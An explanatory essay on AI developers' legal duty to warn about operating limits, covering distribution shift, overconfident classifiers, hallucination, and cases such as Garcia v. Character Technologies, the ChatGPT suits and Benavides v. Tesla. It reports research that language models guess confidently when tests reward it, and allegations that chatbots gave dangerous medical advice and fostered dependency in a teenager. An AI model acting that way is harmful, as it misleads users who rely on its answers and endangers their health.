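# The duty to warn about an AI system's operating limits

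## What operating limits are and what a warning about them can do

A duty to warn is a legal obligation to tell people about a danger they would not easily discover. Manufacturers owe it under product liability law, which holds those who make and sell products responsible for the injuries their products cause. Lawyers traditionally sort product defects into three types. In a manufacturing defect, one unit departs from the maker's own design, as when a single ladder in a batch leaves the factory with a cracked rung. In a design defect, the design itself is dangerous, so every unit has the danger however carefully the factory works. In a warning defect, the maker has failed to give the warning or instructions that would have let users avoid a danger that is not obvious. The manufacturer's duty is different from a therapist's duty to alert a person whom a patient threatens, which is familiar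 from the California case *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976).

Warning defects matter in AI because systems tend to work well on some inputs and badly on others, and the bad outputs often look just like the good ones. A system's operating limits are the bounds on input, task, user and setting beyond which nobody has shown that it works acceptably. Two parties can disclose these limits: the developer, which builds a model and supplies it to others, and the deployer, which puts a system to use or offers it to end users. One company may be both.

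### A skin-spot app

A hypothetical app examines photographs of skin spots and flags the spots that a doctor should see. Its developer built it using photographs that clinics took of adult patients, in good light and with good cameras, each labeled with a diagnosis. People use the app at home with phone photographs, some of them of children. It returns either "see a doctor" or "no concern". The serious error is "no concern" for a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, because a family that gets this answer may delay seeing a doctor.

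In the manual for its skin-checking app, Skinive (2025) describes adult users and images of skin from people as young as three. In the Danish edition of its *Instructions for Use*, SkinVision rules out use on anyone under 18. The reliability of such apps is also under public discussion. Euronews published *AI-powered apps often fail to detect skin cancer, study finds* (2026) on 1 December.

### Training data, test data and distribution shift

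The developer of the skin-spot app splits its labelled photographs into training data and test data. It adjusts the model's internal numbers until the outputs match the diagnoses in the training data, then uses the test data to estimate how often the model is right on photographs it was not trained on. The estimate is sound only if future photographs resemble those in the test data. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe this as the "closed-world assumption" and note that developers often make it.

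If X is a photograph and Y is the correct answer about it, the joint distribution P(X, Y) describes how often each kind of photograph occurs with each answer. Stated exactly, the assumption is that P(X, Y) is the same in the clinic and the home. If it is, the clinic estimate also applies in the home. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey of the field, treats data as out-of-distribution whenever the joint distributions differ. The change from one distribution to the other is a distribution shift, and an out-of-distribution input is one that differs in kind from the data on which the developer trained or tested the model.

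The skin-spot app faces two kinds of shift at once. Phone photographs cause a covariate shift, in which the mix of images, P(X), changes but the right answer for any given spot, P(Y | X), stays the same, since bad light doesn't change whether a spot is a melanoma. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. According to *From ABCD to AI*, a comparative study of AI models in melanoma screening, apps that claim 95% sensitivity (the share of real cancers that they flag) in retrospective trials often struggle to reach 80% when ordinary people take the pictures. An app with 80% sensitivity misses 20 cancers in a hundred, compared with 5 at 95%.

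Using the system on children introduces a semantic shift, in which the relation between image and answer changes. Refolo, Raimondi and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Challenges in Ultra-Rare Cancers*, put melanoma at 1.3 to 1.6 cases per million children under 15 and describe its presentation as atypical compared with adult cases. A spot that looks the same on a child and an adult can therefore call for different answers, and a better camera would not help. The developer also can't easily solve the problem by collecting more data, because at that rate a million children would supply only one or two melanomas.

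*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, gives three reasons why a model with almost no error on its own data may fail elsewhere. The new inputs may lie in a region that the old data never covered, the correct answers may follow a different rule, or the model may depend on a shortcut that worked only in the old data. For example, if clinic staff tended to lay a ruler beside suspicious spots, a model could score well partly by detecting rulers, which wouldn't appear in photographs taken at home. Test photographs from the same clinics have the same gap in coverage, follow the same rule and contain the same rulers, so a good test score cannot reveal these problems.

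Testing on a different collection is the obvious remedy, but it helps less when the two collections are very similar. In *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026) compared 29 public datasets of skin images and found several pairs so alike that training on one and testing on the other may amount to an internal test.

### Why the output still looks confident

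A model usually gives clear, confident-looking output even when the input is unfamiliar, partly because of how a classifier works. A classifier computes a score for each possible answer and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. The skin-spot app has only two possible answers, so it gives one of them even for a photograph of a carpet.

The conversion depends on the gap between the scores. Scores of 2 and 1 become 73% and 27%, while scores of 20 and 10 become 99.995% and 0.005%. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that in a very common class of neural network the gap grows without bound as inputs get more extreme. Such a network divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a straight-line function of the input. Moving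 an input far enough from the training data in almost any direction puts it in a region that never ends. There the gap grows at a steady rate, so the confidence in one answer approaches 100%.

The proof does not apply directly to photographs, because pixel brightness has a minimum and a maximum, so an image cannot move outward forever. But the behaviour occurs with images too. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark of models that handle both images and text, reports confident false predictions on out-of-distribution pictures. Hein and colleagues also showed that an older kind of network avoids the problem. It scores an input by its distance from the training examples, and gives nearly equal percentages to all answers when the input is far from them.

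Large language models have a version of the same fault for somewhat different reasons. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked one model for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Their explanation begins with the first stage of training, which fits a model to the patterns in a huge body of text. A model easily learns what a date looks like, but a particular person's birthday follows no pattern, so if the training text mentions it once or never, the model can produce a date but has little basis for getting it right. On their analysis, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has completed only this stage should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

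Later training could correct this, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined are graded this way. They list unfamiliar prompts as a separate cause of error, such as "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", which may be rare in the training text and may trip up some models.

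Fluent answers can mislead readers who don't discount the fluency. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) names users' tendency to trust confident-sounding outputs uncritically as one reason AI failures differ from the mistakes of human professionals. It also reports that fabricated answers have become less common, but that leading models still give confident wrong answers at significant rates.

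### Known failures, untested conditions and unforeseen failures

What a developer can usefully include in a warning depends on how much anyone knows about the limit. Some conditions are known to cause failure because someone has tested them and measured the result. The developer can name other conditions but has no figures for them because nobody has tested them. Still other failures are unforeseen, so a warning cannot list them yet.

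Testing can turn an untested condition into a known failure. *Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?* (Cincinnati Children's, 2026) describes an experiment in which a team led by the hospital trained models to detect an enlarged heart on adult chest X-rays, then ran them on X-rays of healthy children. The models wrongly flagged the youngest most often, especially those under two. Childhood had been an untested condition for these models until the experiment showed that they raise false alarms in children, which a maker could then state in a warning. Other products may fail differently. A skin-spot app might miss cancers in children, and only a test on children would show it.

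Untested conditions are common in medical AI. In *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, Lu, Hua and Erdman reviewed public imaging datasets and found that children accounted for 6,026 of the 512,608 records that gave an age. A third of the images gave none. They also cite a 2023 count in which only 22 of 692 medical AI devices had both a transparent evaluation on children and US approval for use on them. For skin, Gröger and colleagues put children at 3.0% of 1.1 million public images, against 31.2% of the comparison population. Few of those images had complete records, so the researchers used a model to infer many of the ages and checked it against five dermatologists on 150 cases. The figure covers only public data, so a company with its own photographs may have better coverage, but the company has to disclose that.

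Unforeseen failures are harder to illustrate, because anyone who can describe a failure has already foreseen it. Suppose a phone maker issues an update that automatically retouches skin in photos, and the retouching smooths away the irregular edge that an app uses to recognise a melanoma. The app's developer may not have thought of this. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a warehouse robot that meets a new type of obstacle, and they hold that designers cannot eliminate or even anticipate all such events. Bengio and colleagues make a stronger claim about general-purpose AI, which is that its developers often cannot anticipate specific failures or demonstrate that they will not occur.

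Some of this ignorance can be reduced. Gröger and colleagues placed skin images as points in a space where similar images lie close together, then searched for holes, regions with almost no points. They describe what is missing there as "unknown unknowns", real conditions that the data lack. The most prominent hole was among diseases of the nail. Once someone has identified that hole, a developer can no longer treat it as unforeseen.

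A statement of intended use does not cover all of a system's operating limits. Engineers of automated vehicles write one called the operational design domain, which sets out the conditions under which a system is designed to function. Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs to show what it leaves out. A system designed to read European road signs may fail on a Chinese sign, which is outside its domain. It may also fail on a rare European sign because the training images included too few examples, or on another sign that the model failed to learn despite plenty of examples. The last two signs are inside the domain, so a driver who reads the statement learns only about the Chinese sign.

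A warning is most useful for known failures, because it can specify the condition, the error and the harm. For an untested condition, it can state that nobody has checked how the system performs and what is at stake if the system is wrong. A warning written in advance can't be specific about an unforeseen failure. The remaining options are to have the system detect unusual inputs as they arrive and to tell users once someone has found the problem.

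### Warnings, instructions and disclaimers

The developer of the skin-spot app could disclose the limit about children with a warning, which states a danger and its consequences: "Do not rely on a 'no concern' result for anyone under 18. We have not tested the app on children, and it may miss a melanoma." An instruction, such as "Photograph adult skin only, in daylight," explains how to use the product but not what might happen if a parent ignores it. A disclaimer, such as "Results may be inaccurate and do not replace medical advice," is a general statement that a system may be wrong or that its maker accepts no responsibility. This disclaimer is true of every photograph taken with the app, so it gives a parent no reason to treat a child's spot differently from an adult's.

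Actual products mix these forms. Skinive's manual has a disclaimer near the top, "For informational purposes only NOT a diagnostic tool", directly below a line that identifies the app as a certified medical device. The English edition of SkinVision's *Instructions for Use* is far more specific. The company advises against photographing spots under a nail, close to a scar, among a rash or on darker skin types, the last because of the camera's limitations. An entry such as "under the nail" is an instruction. To make it a warning, the company would have to add what can go wrong if someone photographs the nail anyway. The kind of limit behind an entry also matters. An exclusion of under-18s could mean that the app did badly in tests on that group or that it was never tested on them, and a parent might reasonably act differently in the two cases.

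### Documents, interface and signals during use

A developer or deployer can disclose limits in three places. One is a document, such as a manual, a set of instructions or a technical report. Documents have room for detail. Skin Analytics' *Instructions for Use (For Patients)* (2026) runs to 19 pages, with separate sections for "Limitations of Use" and warnings. But a parent with a worried child and a phone in hand may never open the file.

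The second place for a warning is the interface. The skin-spot app could ask the age of the person in the picture before it opens the camera, or print the sentence about children beside the result. A warning there reaches people when they are deciding what to do, but a screen holds little text, so the developer has to choose which limits to include.

The third is a signal that the system gives during use about a particular input. The app might report that a photograph is too dark, or that it resembles nothing in the training data, and give no result. Only this kind of signal might catch the retouched photographs that nobody foresaw. But it must rely on something more dependable than the app's own percentage, because Hein and colleagues proved that the percentage can be highest for inputs far from the training data.

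## When the law requires a warning

A developer may know about an operating limit and still have no legal duty to warn of it. Before considering the wording of a warning, a US court asks whether the system is a product, whether the developer knew or could have known of the risk, and whether users could already see the danger. Most US product liability law is state law made by judges, so the answers vary by state. The European Union has a directive on product liability, and a new version covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

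### Is an AI system a product?

Product status matters because strict liability applies to products, not services. Under strict liability, a seller is liable for injuries from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. If ChatGPT is a service, an injured user can still sue its developer, OpenAI, for negligence, but must show that the company was careless. *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a set of slides from George Mason University, notes that some would call the law on products "highly punitive".

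Judges developed these rules for physical objects. Their usual guide is the Restatement of Torts, a summary of judge-made law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. Section 402A of the Second Restatement (1965) sets out strict liability and lists a car, a water heater and a chair as examples of products, but doesn't define the term. Section 19 of the Third Restatement on products liability (1998) defines a product as tangible personal property that someone distributes commercially. It also includes other things, such as electricity, when their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible personal property.

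The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied these rules to a chatbot in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had spent months talking to chatbots that play fictional people on the app Character.AI before he died by suicide. Garcia sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google, and they asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim. The order of 21 May 2025 therefore contains no findings about what the app did or what caused the death.

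Conway held that the app is a product for claims that arise from defects in the app itself "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Earlier courts had refused to treat the ideas in a video game as a product, but a Florida trial court had treated the Lyft app as one when a man hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the app had distracted the driver. Garcia complained about both content, such as the sexual nature of the conversations, and design, including the lack of an age check and the human mannerisms that the company gave its chatbots. Conway let the product claims proceed because, on the facts alleged, the design defects had made the harmful conversations possible.

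On the failure-to-warn claim, the defendants argued that Garcia had to allege that she habitually restricted her son's use of technology or read software warnings. Conway knew of no authority for this requirement and found it enough that Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app had she known of its dangers. Conway also accepted that the defendants could owe a duty of care, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that they could control. The defendants also argued that the First Amendment protects the chatbots' output as speech, but Conway was "not prepared to hold" that at this stage.

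Some summaries overstate the ruling and others understate it. Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement from Garcia's lawyers, credits Conway with reaching the core issue of whether the language model is a defective product, but she did not decide whether anything was defective. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the product question as having "remained open", which overlooks her holding on design claims. Bosman, Park and Robinson quote the limiting words in *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. According to Mondaq, the parties settled before the court reached the merits. The order doesn't bind other courts, though they may find it persuasive.

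Conway's distinction is hard to apply at an operating limit, because the failure there is usually a wrong answer. If the skin-spot app returns "no concern" for a melanoma, the fault could lie in the app or in the information it supplies. An older case, *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), offers some help. Two people used a published guide to identify wild mushrooms, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the book's content was not a product. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, but the Ninth Circuit considered charts different because pilots use them much as they use a compass. It also suggested that software might be a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed for. An app that sorts photographs into two groups looks more like the chart, while a chatbot discussing philosophy looks more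 like the book. The same chatbot recommending a dose of medicine falls somewhere in between.

### Where the ChatGPT suits stand

The same dispute is now before the Superior Court of California on a larger scale. On 3 February 2026 a judge there ordered twelve suits against OpenAI to proceed together as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The plaintiffs who requested this allege that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing, failed to warn consumers of its risks and designed it in ways that fostered psychological dependency. OpenAI supported the request, and two other plaintiffs opposed it. The order settled only procedure and paused the cases, including any challenges to the complaints, until a trial judge took over.

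By 1 December, the group of suits against OpenAI before Judge Ethan Schulman had grown to 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, while the families argue that design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety, are product defects. The court had not resolved duty, defect or causation in *Raine v. OpenAI*, one of the original twelve suits, when Mondaq published its article.

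Two other California suits concern medical answers, so they are closer to the skin-spot app. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a Florida pastor's allegation that inaccurate advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* covers parents' allegation that the chatbot drew up a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping their daughter alive. If the allegations are true, each patient relied on a wrong answer much as a family might rely on a wrong "no concern".

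OpenAI also faces suits in federal court. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a case about a man who killed his mother and himself. He ruled this way because a parallel state case would not resolve every claim, so the ruling does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn. The claim against OpenAI in that suit is closer to *Tarasoff* than to a claim about failing to warn of operating limits, because the alleged danger came from what a user intended to do.

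On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Florida had sued in June. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that the October suits rest on state consumer protection laws. These laws forbid businesses to deceive customers and generally cover services as well as goods, so a state can win without first showing that ChatGPT is a product.

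*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) identifies the states' main charge against OpenAI as making unfounded claims of safety. The states also allege that OpenAI falsely presents ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable", and they cite harms including dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. OpenAI replies that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them (*States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, Fortune, 2026). If the states' theory succeeds, a developer could be liable for overstating a system's reliability even where product liability law does not require a warning.

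### Could the developer have known of the risk?

Even if a court treats a system as a product, strict liability in most states does not require the developer to warn of a danger that nobody could have known about. Comment j to section 402A, an official note on how to apply the section, requires a seller to warn if it knows of a danger or should know of it through "reasonable, developed human skill and foresight". Section 2(c) of the Third Restatement similarly treats a product as defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced its "foreseeable risks of harm" and their absence makes it not reasonably safe.

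New Jersey's Supreme Court once took the opposite view. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp.* (1982), workers with asbestos-related diseases sued companies that had sold asbestos products without warnings. The companies wanted to argue that nobody knew of the danger at the time. The court refused to allow this defence, reasoning that strict liability concerns the product's danger, not the seller's conduct. It also reasoned that manufacturers can spread the cost of injuries through their prices, and that liability would push them to invest in safety research. Finally, it doubted that juries could work out what science might have discovered decades earlier.

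Two years later, the same court decided *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984). Carol Feldman's teeth had turned grey after she took Declomycin, an antibiotic, as a young child. The court limited *Beshada* to its own circumstances and held that a drug company must warn only of dangers that it knew or could have known of when it sold the drug. But the company had to prove that information about a danger was not reasonably available.

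California's Supreme Court also allowed the defence in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp.* (1991), a case about an electrician exposed to asbestos in a naval shipyard. The court held that a plaintiff must show the manufacturer failed to warn of a "particular risk" that was known or knowable from the best scientific knowledge of the time. Strict liability is still easier to prove than negligence, because the manufacturer cannot avoid liability by showing that a reasonable company would also have decided against a warning. The *Anderson* rule would apply to strict liability claims in the California suits against OpenAI if the court finds that ChatGPT is a product.

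Massachusetts took longer to stop treating manufacturers as if they had known every risk that later came to light. Its highest court abandoned this approach in *Vassallo v. Baxter Healthcare Corp.* (1998), a case about silicone breast implants, after noting that few other states still followed it. The new rule covers risks that were reasonably foreseeable at the time of sale or that reasonable testing could have revealed. It also holds a manufacturer to the knowledge of an expert in its field. Florence Vassallo still won, because the jury had separately found negligence.

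The expert and testing standards make it much harder for AI developers to plead ignorance. The maker of an X-ray model trained on adults would struggle to claim it didn't know about the false alarms that Cincinnati Children's reported, because a court would expect an expert to know such work.

A developer also cannot protect itself by not testing. The Third Restatement, like *Vassallo*, treats a seller as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed. Phone photographs are easy to collect, so the developer of the skin-spot app would probably be responsible for knowing how the app performs on them. Melanoma in children, however, is so rare that the developer may be unable to measure the app's miss rate for it before launch. Even so, the developer knows that it has no figure and that the disease can look different in children, so the risk is foreseeable even though its size is unknown.

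### Does knowing that failures will occur create a duty?

It is harder to decide whether a developer must warn about failures it did not foresee. The developer of the skin-spot app did not predict a phone update that smooths skin, but it knows that some change in the photographs will eventually cause the model to fail. An injured user could argue that this general knowledge is enough to create a duty to warn. Negligence law does not usually require a defendant to have foreseen the exact sequence of events, and in *Garcia*, Conway relied on a Florida rule under which "a generalized and foreseeable risk" creates a duty. The user could add that the developer knows the app may give highly confident results for photographs unlike its training data, which users cannot see for themselves.

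Comment k to section 402A also gives the user some support. It deals partly with new drugs that nobody has had time to prove safe, and protects their sellers from strict liability only if they give a proper warning where the situation calls for one. By analogy, a developer that leaves many conditions untested when it releases a system should at least disclose that.

The developer's reply is that every drug company knows a new drug may have undiscovered side effects. If this counted as knowledge of each side effect, the defence in *Feldman*, *Anderson* and *Vassallo* would be worthless and the law would return to *Beshada*. *Anderson* requires a particular risk, and the Third Restatement excludes liability for harm from unforeseeable reactions to a new drug. A warning that "the app may fail in ways we have not foreseen" would also be only a disclaimer, so a plaintiff would struggle to show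 that it would have prevented the injury.

Whether the developer knew of the risk depends on how broadly a court describes it. The developer did not know that a phone update that smooths skin would cause failures, but did know that the system could give confident wrong results on photographs unlike those it was tested on. The older cases don't settle which description to use, because each concerned a specific kind of harm from a specific material or drug.

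The broader description seems right when the developer knows how a system fails and users do not. The developer could then reasonably have to warn that the app may return "no concern" for an unusual photograph without indicating doubt, and that a family could miss a melanoma as a result. The developer would not have to name the update. This duty is narrower than the one the injured user wants, and the user would still have to prove that the warning would have made a difference.

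### Was the danger obvious?

A manufacturer need not warn of a danger that users recognise or should recognise, such as the sharpness of a knife. Comment j to section 402A gives the example of drinking too much alcohol. The Third Restatement explains that such a warning adds little safety and may lead people to ignore the warnings that matter. A plaintiff's own knowledge can also defeat a claim. Conway noted in *Garcia* that under Florida law a plaintiff who already knew the risk cannot show that the missing warning caused the injury.

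Developers can argue that everyone now knows chatbots make mistakes. A Georgia court accepted a similar argument in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a defamation case. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company warned users about inaccuracies and a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact. But the journalist had checked the claim and found it was false, so the case gives a developer much less help against a patient who believed the answer and acted on it.

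Knowing that chatbots make mistakes is also different from knowing which answers to distrust. A parent may know that apps make errors but not that a developer built this one from photographs of adults. *Liriano v. Hobart Corp.* (1999) supports the distinction. A 17-year-old shop worker lost his hand in a meat grinder after someone had removed its safety guard. The Second Circuit, another federal appeals court, accepted that the danger of a meat grinder might be obvious but upheld the jury's verdict against the manufacturer, because a warning could also have told the worker that guards existed and that he should not use the grinder without one. A chatbot developer might likewise have to disclose which tasks produce the most errors and where a user can get a more reliable answer.

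If reasonable people could disagree about whether a danger was obvious, a jury normally decides. Courts have faced this question for drivers using Tesla's Autopilot, and the answer for a chatbot may depend on its users' age and how its developer advertises it. Bengio and colleagues describe a tendency to trust confident outputs uncritically, which is evidence that many people do not recognise the danger when it matters. A company that has advertised its system as trustworthy will also find it awkward to argue that users should have recognised the danger.

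### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

In the EU, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which replaces a 1985 directive, expressly includes software in its definition of a product. Its recitals, the explanatory text at the front, mention AI systems and cover software whether it runs on a user's device or in the cloud. OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service would therefore carry much less weight there. But the recitals exclude information, such as the content of an e-book, so parties could still dispute whether a chatbot's wrong answer is a software defect or merely information. The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

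Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. The directive has no separate category for warning defects. A court considers all the circumstances, including the instructions, reasonably foreseeable uses, the needs of the intended users and whether the product can keep learning after sale. The lack of a warning about children would count against the skin-spot app, but under the recitals, a warning alone cannot make a defective product safe.

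The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. This is difficult when only the developer has the test results, so the directive gives claimants several forms of help:

- A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product is defective.
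- The court also presumes a defect if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage.
- If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes the causal link.
- If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or causal link is likely. The court then presumes it. The recitals give machine learning as an example of complex technology.

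The defendant can rebut each of these presumptions. Suppose the skin-spot app misses a melanoma in a child and the family asks for the developer's test results by age. If the developer ignores a court order to disclose them, the court presumes a defect. If the results show that the developer never tested the app on children, the family can use that gap to argue that a defect is likely, and can argue that the model is too complex for them to prove more.

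The directive also has a defence for unknowable risks. Under Article 11, a manufacturer avoids liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the company knew. The test also covers the period in which the manufacturer keeps control of the product, so a developer that regularly updates an app cannot rely only on what was knowable at launch. Member states may restrict the defence in some circumstances. For unforeseen failures, the outcome again depends on how broadly a court describes the defect, but the manufacturer has the burden of proof.

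Only individuals can claim, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data. Someone who paid too much tax because of a chatbot's advice would need another basis for a claim.

The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still governs earlier ones. An AI system released before that date can come under the new rules if its developer substantially modifies it later. Member states have until the same date to transpose the new directive into national law. Claimants in a state that misses the deadline will be in a weaker position, because an individual cannot enforce a directive against a private company. They would have to rely on existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far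 as possible, or seek compensation from the state for its delay.

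## What makes a warning legally adequate: the Tesla Autopilot case

Once a developer has a duty to warn, a court must decide whether its warning was good enough and whether a better one would have prevented the injury. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida considered both questions in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot. Judge Beth Bloom set out her reasoning on 26 June 2025 in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Tesla had asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. A judge grants it only if no reasonable jury could find for the other side, so Bloom had to view the evidence in the plaintiffs' favour and leave real disputes to a jury.

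### The crash on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Autopilot a few miles from his home in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot combined Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which kept the car at a set speed and a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, with Autosteer, which kept it in its lane. The cruise control limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. Then he dropped his phone and bent down to find it.

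The road ended at a T-intersection with a stop sign. The car detected the sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it did not brake or sound an alarm about them. It went through the intersection and hit the Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Angulo was seriously injured.

In the three months McGee owned the car, Autopilot shut him out 23 times for not paying attention, which is called a "strikeout". He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and switching Autopilot on again. On his last trip he had one strikeout, and one more chime would have led to another.

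Card Sound Road was also a poor match for Autopilot's operational design domain, the conditions in which it was designed to work. In the owner's manual, Tesla described Autosteer as intended only for highways and limited-access roads, with a fully attentive driver, and told drivers not to use it on city streets, in construction zones or where there might be cyclists or pedestrians. Card Sound Road is a mostly unlit, two-lane rural road where people often walk and stop their cars, but Tesla's software still let drivers use Autopilot there.

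Tesla argued that this definition of the domain leaves out the driver's role. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, an industry category in which the driver must watch the road at all times and decide when using the system is appropriate. On this view, it was McGee's choice to use Autopilot on Card Sound Road.

Angulo and the representative of Benavides Leon's estate made four claims, and Bloom rejected two of them. The plaintiffs suggested that mistakes in AI software might count as manufacturing defects, but Bloom found no evidence that McGee's Autopilot differed from Tesla's intended design. Their negligent misrepresentation claim failed because they had not relied on anything Tesla said. The claims for design defect and failure to warn went to trial. Neither plaintiff had been using the car, but Florida courts regularly let bystanders sue over a warning the user should have received.

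### Was the danger distracted driving or reliance on Autopilot?

Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn because every licensed driver knows the danger of not watching the road. Bloom accepted that a manufacturer need not warn of obvious or known dangers, but she disagreed with Tesla about which danger was at issue. She asked whether it was obviously dangerous to rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision.

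Obviousness depends on what a reasonable person would recognise, so Bloom looked at what Tesla had told the public. The name "Autopilot" arguably overstated what the car could do. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had claimed that Teslas on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers, and a safety report on Tesla's website purported to show something similar. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself.

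The evidence of confusion was modest. Those 47 drivers were only 7% of the sample, and Mary Cummings, an expert witness for the plaintiffs, conceded that she had no scientific study showing that the name confused users. But Bloom found the evidence enough to leave the question to a jury.

There was no evidence that McGee had heard Musk's claims. This made no difference to an objective test. But according to Tesla's post-trial motion (Tesla, 2025), Bloom did not let the plaintiffs use Musk's statements to justify punitive damages, because statements that McGee never heard had not caused the crash.

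Bloom then considered what McGee knew. McGee testified that he understood that the car was not self-driving and would not stop at stop signs, and that he was responsible for controlling it. But he also said he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes and stop for a parked car. Bloom compared him to a ship's captain who is responsible for the voyage but believes the first mate can safely take over. A jury could therefore find that McGee did not fully appreciate the danger.

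Bloom was right to separate responsibility for supervising a system from knowledge of what it can do. People can accept that responsibility and still supervise badly because nobody has told them how the system fails.

Business groups supporting Tesla on appeal attack this part of the case in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They argue that nobody would expect a warning about speeding past a stop sign in a car without Autopilot, so Tesla should not owe one merely because it added a safety feature. They also caution, as the Third Restatement does, that needless warnings lead people to ignore the others.

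The comparison with an ordinary car leaves out that Autopilot might lead a driver to expect the car to stop for a parked vehicle. But the Chamber's argument has some force in McGee's case, because he knew that the car would not stop at the stop sign, and stopping there himself would have prevented the crash.

### Why the screen messages were only instructions

Because a duty might exist, Bloom next examined the messages on the car's touchscreen. Before using Autosteer for the first time, drivers had to enable it while parked. A message told them to enable it only if they were willing to pay close attention to the road and be ready to override the system. Each time they used Autosteer after that, a message told them to keep both hands on the wheel and be prepared to take over.

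Florida law requires a warning to make the potential harm apparent and to be intense enough that a reasonable person would take care in proportion to the danger. Courts look for wording about what could happen if someone does not use the product as directed, such as serious injury or death. Tesla's screen messages did not mention any consequence, so Bloom considered them closer to instructions than warnings. Instructions alone do not satisfy the duty to warn, so Tesla could not rely on the messages to win the case before trial.

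CarComplaints' news article *Benavides v. Tesla* incorrectly reports that Bloom treated the warnings in the owner's manual as instructions. She described only the on-screen messages that way.

Tesla replied that the plaintiffs were demanding "an additional warning to follow its warnings", and considered it beyond obvious that ignoring a car's instructions can be fatal. The danger is obvious when the instruction is to steer or brake, but less obvious when it is to supervise a system that seems to be steering and braking well on its own. A driver who believes the car will stop for obstacles may see little risk in looking away.

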